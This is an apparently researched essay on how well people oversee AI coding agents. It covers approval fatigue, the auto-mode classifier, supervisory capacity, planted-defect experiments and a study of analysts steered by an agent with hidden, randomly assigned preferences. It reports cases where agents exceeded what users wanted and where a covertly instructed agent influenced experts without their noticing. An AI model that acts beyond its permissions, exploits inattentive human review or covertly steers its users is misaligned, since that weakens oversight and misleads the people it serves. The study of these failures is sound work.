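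So individuals do change, and self-selection probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's figures either. But the change Yu and colleagues found looks less reassuring than a move to active monitoring. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Reviewers who became more approving tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues consider this more consistent with habituation, in which people inspect less after repeated good experiences, than with well-founded trust alone.

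The drop in comments is weaker evidence of less careful review than it seems, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. Comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. Companies also updated the agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code improved. If it did, approving more of it was reasonable. The median response time also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but reviewers probably spent most of that time on other things.

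### What approving each step was worth

If people hardly read permission prompts, they lose little oversight by switching them off. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. They also described approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August 2026, the company put the acceptance rate at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

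A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because a perfectly careful person will approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 are harmless. Smaller studies that asked people about their habits give better evidence. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and should not count as evidence of growing trust.

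The best evidence comes from an experiment with planted errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the miss rate *m* introduced earlier was 86%.

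About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Programmers may be more careful on their own machines, though they may also have clicked through thousands of prompts before they see a dangerous one.

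Anthropic reported in the same post that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, which fits a shift in attention from small decisions to large ones. The rejection rate doesn't measure what share of errors they catch, because people may reject a sound plan when they prefer a different approach, and nobody planted errors in the plans to test this.

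### A second AI in place of the person

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action. According to Anthropic's engineers, actions that only read or search files are allowed automatically, as are edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can review and reverse them. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and actions that reach outside the project. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the person.

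The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that persuasive ones could not lead the classifier to make a bad decision. A human approver lacks this protection, and often reads the agent's explanation of why a step is necessary just before deciding whether to allow it.

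Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their judgement to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

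The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic's engineers collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses they examined, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user might write "clean up the PR" without meaning that Claude could overwrite the project's history. The engineers concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

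Few people seem to belong to the careful group. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had bypassed them at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. It also reported that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may not be entirely due to auto mode's classifier.

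Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. During the February study, the default was to approve each step. People who start using Claude Code now may never approve steps one by one, which will make it harder to tell from future usage figures whether people move to auto-approval as they gain experience. Reading approval prompts, even inattentively, may also have taught some beginners what the agent does and where it tends to go wrong, but none of these studies tested this.

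### Several agents at once

When an agent no longer stops to ask for approval, its user has spare time, and some people use it to start another agent. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers and researchers at one organisation who regularly run several agents in parallel. All had done so at least ten times, and ten of them more than 30 times. Eight said they usually ran three at once. On average, the 14 participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several agents, 49% with one and 6% with none.

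Participants usually made the change because of waiting. One compared it to the old joke about programmers idling while their code compiles. With five or six agents running, there was always a question to answer or a mistake to correct. Participants also forgot what they had told an agent, and came back to find it had been stuck for some time. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response.

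In 30 days of Claude Code data, Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that users mostly ran one or two agents at a time. But they have an incentive to run more. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which covers seven technical staff, suggests that running more agents at once may contribute to larger time savings, although the method probably overstates the size of the savings.

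Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and flags those that need attention. Sixteen developers tried short sets of coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard they ran 3.25 agents at their busiest, compared with 2.31 without, and completed 5.69 of six tasks instead of 4.19. They also said they would be comfortable supervising four agents in future, up from 2.56. But it is much easier to know that an agent has finished than to know whether it did the job properly, and the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

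### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers in robotics worked on this problem long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If a robot can work unattended for a time *U* and then needs attention for a time *I*, that share is *I* / (*I* + *U*). The number of robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out, is the inverse:

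agents per person = (*I* + *U*) / *I* = *U* / *I* + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to as many other robots as interaction periods fit into that time. The "+ 1" is the original robot.

Suppose a coding agent can work for 12 minutes before it needs attention, and a quick check takes 3 minutes. One person can then supervise 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents. If a proper review takes 9 minutes, the person can supervise only two, because 12 / 9 + 1 is about 2.3.

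Even these numbers are too high. With five agents and 3-minute checks, the person is busy for all 15 minutes of every cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that limit, the person could run only three agents with quick checks, or one with proper reviews.

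The formula also assumes that the person attends to each agent as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell studied people supervising simulated drones and added *W*, the time a drone waits because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed the problem. The formula then becomes *U* / (*I* + *W*) + 1. Including this wait cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest source of delay was operators not noticing that a drone needed help. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions, the arrangement closest to auto-approve.

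Unattended time is harder to measure for a coding agent than for a robot. Crandall and colleagues define it as the time before performance drops below a chosen threshold, so a stricter threshold means shorter unattended periods and fewer robots that one person can supervise. An observer can see when a robot has stopped in front of a tree, but a coding agent that has misunderstood the task may keep producing tidy code and passing its own tests for another half an hour. By a strict threshold, its unattended time ended when it misunderstood the task.

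In practice, people decide when to check by how long they feel able to look away. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner, so *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The larger this gap, the further the team falls short of its potential. Programmers waste time on needless checks if they underestimate the agent and let mistakes accumulate if they overestimate it.

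The programmer in the example could go from two agents to five by cutting each review from 9 minutes to 3, even if the agents got no better. That might be reasonable if the last six minutes of each review rarely turned up anything serious. To find out, someone would have to recheck a sample of the work after the quick reviews and count what those reviews missed.

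## When programmers inspect an agent's code: an experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a coding agent's errors programmers miss. They gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes made mistakes the researchers had chosen in advance. When a mistake triggered no warning, the programmers missed it more often than not, and they were usually confident that the code was right. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 other people about when they stop checking.

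### When people stop checking

The interviewees were students and working professionals who regularly used generative AI. They said they checked the AI's work more when a task mattered, and less when they were short of time, bored by the task or confident in the AI. One checked at first, then stopped once satisfied that the AI was doing a good job. This is complacency, although the interviewee described it as a deliberate choice.

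Some programmers stayed busy without evaluating the code. One said a long exchange with an AI could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked. Another would ask an agent to build something, then try a few functions and move on without reading the code.

Not all the interviewees knew when they had stopped checking. One did, and called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not notice if they were very busy. Several found out only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist. Interviews like these can't show how common such lapses are, because people can only describe the ones they discovered.

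### Six functions and their defects

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old. Six rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. In a single session, each participant used the agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with an error that caused automatic checks to fail, and one with a silent defect that passed the checks. A comment beside the failed checks explained the visible error.

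Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass the checks before they handed it over, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

The silent defects were ordinary programming mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues counted one as resolved only if the participant had fixed it.

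| What the function should do | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
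| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a person's first-listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up what each member owes | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second, so the miss rate, *m*, fell from 72% to 49%. Feedback probably helped. One participant said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped.

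Programmers at work seldom get a list of the silent defects they missed, so the first-round rate is closer to everyday conditions in that respect. But the tasks had no real consequences, and another participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. Results also differed widely between tasks, which is another reason not to treat either percentage as a general catch rate. A study with six defects like the back-to-back classes would have found almost no effective oversight.

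### Confidence and actual checking

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code worked. For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 when they handed over the code. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 when they had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had resolved it. In the second, the averages were 3.94 and 4.22.

Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the gap must be repair time, because a person who finds a defect also has to fix it and test the new version.

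An experiment without repairs found a smaller gap in the same direction. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they recognised and 97 seconds on the incorrect ones they accepted.

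Programmers may spend extra time because they already suspect a defect, and the extra time may also help them resolve it. When ten more programmers thought aloud during the same kind of task, those who worked through a counterexample had usually already begun to doubt the assertion. Extra time doesn't guarantee success, either. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the overlapping classes, where one of the 12 resolved the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the members' bills, where nine did.

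Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and this rating was more useful than their confidence, averaging 4.14 on resolved tasks and 3.49 on missed ones. Of the sixteen people who resolved one of their two silent defects and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they resolved, and one rated themselves less thorough. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, since those who generally rated themselves highly hadn't spent longer or run more tests than the rest.

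Keyboard activity could also mislead an observer. On tasks where participants resolved the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but the researchers could not observe this directly. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful inspections from unsuccessful ones.

### Knowing Python and knowing agents

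Beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the overall correlation was barely statistically significant. Kaufman and colleagues, with a larger sample, found no evidence that Python expertise predicted who would judge assertions correctly.

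Both results may be right. Kaufman and colleagues gave participants one line to judge, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues left theirs to decide what could go wrong, find a way to test it and repair the code. Knowing Python can help at more points in the longer process.

Neither study found that experience with AI helped. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often handed multi-step tasks to AI were no more thorough or successful than those who seldom did. The researchers measured experience by self-report rather than months of use, and with only 36 participants they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people become good at checking agents simply by using them a lot. It fits better with the Claude Code data, in which people who knew the subject recovered more often when a session went wrong.

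### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants went beyond the compulsory checks and did some checking of their own, so a lack of such checking explains few of the missed defects. To find out why their own checks so often failed, Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant had tested and what the test could have revealed.

In the billing task, the function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version also ignored refunds. If a member had an approved charge of £40 and a refund of £40, it would return £40 instead of £0.

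A participant might not notice the defect by rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge, which the function handled correctly. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, but the participant would still have to realise that £40 was the wrong answer, correct the code and test it again. Reading the code carefully could also reveal the defect.

The 71 tasks ended as follows:

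| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. In another five, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. A record of someone running the code and questioning the agent would look much the same for many of the successes and failures.

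Participants were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks in the second round than in the first. They produced evidence of the defect in 20 of 35 second-round tasks, up from 15 of 36 in the first round, but this increase could be due to chance. They improved more clearly at recognising the defect once they had produced the evidence, doing so in 19 of those 20 tasks, compared with 11 of the 15 in the first round. They may have been more willing to believe an odd result after learning that the agent's code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

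### Passing tests

Some participants left the evaluation to the agent as well. One copied the instructions into a prompt and asked the agent to handle edge cases, and another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Relying on the agent's tests can work if the person understands what they cover. But an agent that wrongly ignores refunds in its function may also ignore them in its test. The test would then treat £40 as the correct amount owed by the member in the example, and the faulty function would pass.

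*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code. When the AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence that the code works. The treasurer who reconciled March by hand before running the matching script avoided this problem.

Experienced developers rely on passing tests too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 of them. Several treated test results as a guarantee of correct code, and some skimmed the agent's summaries or assumed that it had followed its plan. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, rather than as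 laziness.

This difficulty is also common among developers who have used agents for longer than a laboratory session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Just over half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% said they often encountered plausible but incorrect output. About 38% relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write.

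Silent defects also occur without researchers planting them. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, lists 45 defects that produced no error message but caused wrong output, corrupted data, a wrong picture or a hung program. A test that only checks for error messages will miss such defects, so tests have to compare the actual result with the expected one.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, describes defects in software that had worked when demonstrated. In one case, a fix had silently disabled the checks on what users could enter. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught these defects. One participant, however, abandoned a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary.

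### After a visible failure

Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that a visible failure made them pay attention again. If this effect lasted, occasional obvious errors might keep people alert to hidden ones. The experiment suggests the effect fades quickly, but the evidence is thin.

Overall, visible failures seemed to make no difference. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is weak because about half of the "before" tasks came from the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

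The researchers then grouped the silent defects by what came immediately before them. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 that directly followed the visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 where the agent wrote one correct function in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, so a few unusually careful or careless participants could have produced much of the gap. There also seems to be a small counting error, since the two groups add up to 13 resolved defects but 40% of 35 is 14. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, its result becomes 2 of 11, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant in a simple exact test. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

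*How Can I Trust You?* found a similarly quick recovery in automated driving, though in trust rather than in error detection. People's trust fell after the automation first failed, but ten seconds after a second failure ended, it was already rising again. The group had 20 people, and ten seconds of driving is hard to compare with a programming task.

Knowing about other people's failures may do even less to make developers check an agent's work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey cannot show that knowing about problems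 makes anyone careless, but it suggests that people who are aware of the risks don't necessarily review agents' actions closely.

### When an inspection is worth its cost

People don't need to inspect everything. Inspection takes time, and the interviewees who checked less when little was at stake may have been using their time well. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that over-reliance on AI results from a strategic choice in which people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, engineers' models of how operators monitor machines similarly assume that people's attention to information depends on its expected value and the effort needed to get it.

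A simple calculation shows when an inspection is worthwhile. As before, *e* is the AI's error rate. Let *c* be the catch rate, the chance that an inspection finds an error that is there. Let *L* be the cost of missing an error and *T* the cost of the inspection, both in minutes. Without an inspection, the average loss per output is

*e* × *L*

With an inspection, the person spends *T* minutes and still suffers the loss from any error the inspection misses:

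*T* + *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

The inspection is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*e* × *c* × *L* > *T*

A person should inspect when the chance of an error, times the chance of finding it, times the harm from missing it, outweighs the time and effort of inspecting.

Suppose an inspection takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of errors, and a missed error leads to 300 minutes of lost time. The inspection saves time on average if *e* is greater than 10 / (0.6 × 300), or about 5.6%. A catch rate of 60% is optimistic but possible. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, reports that people who inspect software on their own find 40% to 60% of errors. For errors planted in spreadsheets, the figure is 50% to 60%, even when people look at every formula.

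The rule assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) uses a similar formula but also includes the chance that people get the answer right themselves after rejecting the AI's. In the main sequence of checks that Dissanayake and colleagues traced, participants fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised. At that rate, the threshold in the example would rise from 5.6% to 6.4%.

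A person's skill matters more. The next table applies the rule to the catch rates from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, keeping the 10-minute inspection and the 300-minute loss. The participants chose how long to inspect the code, so the figures only illustrate the rule.

| Python proficiency | Catch rate | Error rate above which inspection pays | Average loss prevented by an inspection if 10% of outputs are wrong |
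|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 16.7% | 20.0% | 5 minutes |
| Intermediate | 39.1% | 8.5% | 12 minutes |
| Advanced | 57.1% | 5.8% | 17 minutes |

If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, a beginner would spend 10 minutes inspecting to save five. Telling beginners to inspect more would waste their time unless they also learned what to look for or passed the work to someone who knew. The same is true of people whose skills have faded. As they catch fewer defects, inspecting becomes less worthwhile, and giving it up can be a sensible response to having already lost the skill.

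Whether an inspection is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. A one-minute test of a refund that caught only a fifth of the serious errors in billing code would still be worth running whenever the error rate was above 1 / (0.2 × 300), or 1.7%. This favours targeted tests, which Dissanayake and colleagues' more successful participants used, over a long general look at the code.

### A reasonable estimate that is too low

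Anyone who applies the rule has to estimate the agent's error rate, and the obvious way is to count the errors they have noticed. Suppose an agent gives a programmer 120 pieces of code and 12 contain a serious error, so the true error rate is 10%. The programmer inspects 100 of the pieces, including ten of the faulty ones, and finds six errors. The programmer misses four errors in the inspected code, and the other two are in code the programmer did not inspect.

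The programmer knows of six errors in 120 pieces, or 5%. At that rate, an inspection would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 300 = 9 minutes but take 10, so by the rule the programmer stops inspecting. At the true error rate, an inspection would prevent an average loss of 18 minutes.

Over the next 100 pieces of code, the expected costs are:

| | Inspect everything | Inspect nothing |
|---|---|---|
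| If 5% are wrong, as the programmer believes | 1,600 minutes | 1,500 minutes |
| If 10% are wrong, as they are | 2,200 minutes | 3,000 minutes |

The programmer expects to save 100 minutes but loses 800. The decision is still reasonable given what they have noticed, because they counted every error they know about and the six they missed look exactly like correct code. A customer may discover the wrong balance months later, or a colleague may fix it without mentioning it. Even if the programmer notices half of the errors, there is a 36% chance that 20 pieces of code in a row will appear to be fine.

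The programmer allows for missed errors when valuing the next inspection but fails to do so when estimating the number of errors from past inspections. If inspections find 60% of errors, six discoveries in 100 inspections suggest there were about ten errors. The programmer could also have compared the time those inspections took with the time they saved. They took 1,000 minutes and prevented six losses of 300 minutes each, or 1,800 minutes in total, so they were worth continuing.

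Few people are likely to keep such a record, and memory is a poor substitute. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how agents had failed them. Participants often couldn't recall the range of failures they had met until the researchers showed them concrete examples. They also considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. If they are right, people are least likely to catch the errors that do the most harm, and anyone who counts only the errors they noticed will underestimate the risks that would justify an inspection.

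To correct an error count for the errors they missed, people need to know what share of errors they catch. They cannot learn this from ordinary work, because nobody has planted a known number of errors in it. Confidence is not a reliable substitute, since participants handed over 34 defects with confidence ratings of 4 or 5.

Once the programmer stops inspecting the code, the estimate becomes even harder to correct. In Biswas's model, simulated users learn whether an answer was right only if they verify it. If they accept it unverified, they receive a weaker signal that tends to make the AI look better than it is. A programmer who has turned on auto-approve and no longer reads the code is in much the same position, because most of the errors they still discover are ones that crash a program or make a test fail.

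Colleagues can reinforce the habit. When Biswas made unverified use more attractive to simulated users who saw their peers doing it, the measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. This result follows from the model's assumptions rather than observations of people, but it shows how a whole team could stop inspecting while each member had a sensible reason to, based on the errors they had seen and what the others were doing.

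## Analysts who followed an agent's randomly assigned preferences

Many professional decisions can't be tested the way code can, because competent people could reasonably choose either option. Researchers therefore can't find out whose judgement settled such a decision by planting an error and counting who catches it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin instead randomly assigned which option an AI agent would favour, then checked whether people chose it. On analytical decisions, people chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

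### A farm cooperative and five decisions

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies or treatments. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service that farms could choose to join. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour and submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

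Farms had volunteered for the service, and well-run farms may have been more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. The analysts had to make four choices to reach an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each choice. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose a farm follows the advice, spends 8% more on fertiliser and labour, and harvests 5% more. Its yield per hectare rises by 5%, which is above the board's threshold, but its yield per pound spent falls by nearly 3%. A cooperative has reason to use the first measure if it is short of land and the second if it is short of cash.

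The analysts also had to choose a method of comparison. With a levels adjustment, they would compare the productivity of enrolled farms with that of the others, allowing statistically for recorded differences such as size. With difference-in-differences, they would compare how much each group changed:

effect = (enrolled after − enrolled before) − (others after − others before)

If yields rise from 5.0 to 5.4 tonnes per hectare on enrolled farms and from 4.8 to 5.0 on the others, the estimated effect is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 tonnes per hectare, or 4% of the enrolled farms' starting yield. Each method relies on an assumption that analysts can't confirm from the data. A levels adjustment is biased if the enrolled farms have better managers and nobody recorded it. Difference-in-differences removes any constant advantage from better managers, but it is biased if those managers were already improving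 their farms faster than everyone else.

Another choice was whether to estimate the effect for all members or only for enrolled farms. One reason to include all members was that the board was considering extending the service to everyone. But farms that never took the advice provide no direct evidence of how they would respond to it, so an estimate for them is partly guesswork.

Finally, the analysts could weight the results by production or count every farm equally. Suppose one large farm grows 900 of the cooperative's 1,000 tonnes and gains 1%, while nine small farms grow the other 100 tonnes and gain 10% each. The average farm gains 9.1%, but the total harvest grows by only 1.9%. The board would extend this service if it treated its members as equals, but close it if it cared about total output.

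The recommendation could also reasonably go either way if the estimate was close to the threshold or the confidence interval included it.

For each of these five decisions, a coin flip set the option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, adds that the agent was not to falsify data and was to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that someone had set the agent's preferences. The coin flips did not depend on the farms or the analyst, so if choices matched them more than half the time, by more than luck would explain, the agent must have influenced those choices.

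### How closely the choices followed the coin

Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four quantities to estimate:

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect (percentage points) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option people chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Whether people recommended extending or closing the service | 17 | 0.069 |
| Whether people recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
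| Whether people abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent's preference made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

The 72-point effect and the 86% agreement are the same result stated two ways. If people follow the agent 86% of the time, they choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% when it favours the alternative, a difference of 72 points. As long as nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip also determined 72% of the decisions, meaning that the person would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. In the other 28%, the person would have made the same choice regardless.

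Fifty people made four decisions each, for a total of about 200. The margin of error on the 86% is roughly 5 to 10 points either way, depending on how similar each person's four choices were. Even if the true figure were 76%, people would still be following the agent far more often than by chance.

The estimated effect on the recommendation is much less certain. An effect of 17 points with a *p*-value of 0.069 implies a 95% interval from about −1 to 35 points. The agent's direct advocacy at this stage may have changed anywhere from none to about a third of the recommendations.

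The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. In the example with one large farm, an analyst who has agreed to weight by production gets an estimate of 1.9%, which leads to "close the service" under the board's own threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical decisions to predict each person's recommendation. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The four randomly assigned preferences have 16 possible combinations, with only about three people for each, so the 82% could well fall in a larger trial. But this indirect influence is plausible, and someone who checked for the agent's influence only on the final decision would miss it.

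KIberblick reports that participants who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them. The 53-point effect implies that they switched about 7% of the time when it agreed with them. This finding probably rests on fewer than 50 decisions, because in 77% of all decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. Many participants may not have had a view yet, since in 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

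Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably predict who resisted. With 50 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience, and nearly a third of the participants had worked in data analysis for two years or less. The participants were also new to farming, whereas an agricultural economist might have arrived with firm views about yield per hectare.

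KIberblick notes that the team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor weakness, because registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result after they have seen the data. The late registration is unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, and two of the four registered estimates were not statistically significant anyway.

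### The recruits who worked without AI

Eleven other recruits did the same analysis without an agent. According to IT之家, 55% of their analyses (about six in 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (about three in 50) of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

This comparison is not randomised, because the coin flips determined what the agent would favour, not who would have an agent. The 11 analysts may have been less skilled, less motivated or less used to working in the way the task required. Because the group is so small, the 95% interval for its rate of serious flaws is wide, from about 23% to 83%. Even 23% is well above 6%, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, but differences between the people in the two groups could explain some or all of it.

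If the agent did cause the improvement, people were sensible to rely on it for the code, and its success there may help explain why they relied on it for everything else. An analyst who watches an agent write correct code faster than they could gets good evidence of its technical ability, but no evidence about whether a small farm should count as much as a large one.

Expertise may protect people better when the agent's work contains errors they can notice. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science hiring test from a major American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often limited their delegation, breaking the task into parts and examining the agent's output, but they finished less. An expert can recognise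 an invalid solution, but both options in the farm study were valid, so an expert who examined the agent's proposal would find no error and might stop there.

### Where people thought their reasons came from

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

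These figures don't prove that participants were deceiving themselves. Someone asked to justify weighting by production will normally give a reason for doing it, not explain how they came to believe it. The number of good arguments for difference-in-differences is also limited, so some participants might have used the same ones without hearing them from the agent. And since each person answered several questions, repeating one of the agent's arguments in any answer was enough to count towards the 77%.

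Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or went along to get the job done. Written justifications could look identical in either case, but an analyst who was persuaded could defend the view against a critic, while one who merely went along might drop it at the first challenge.

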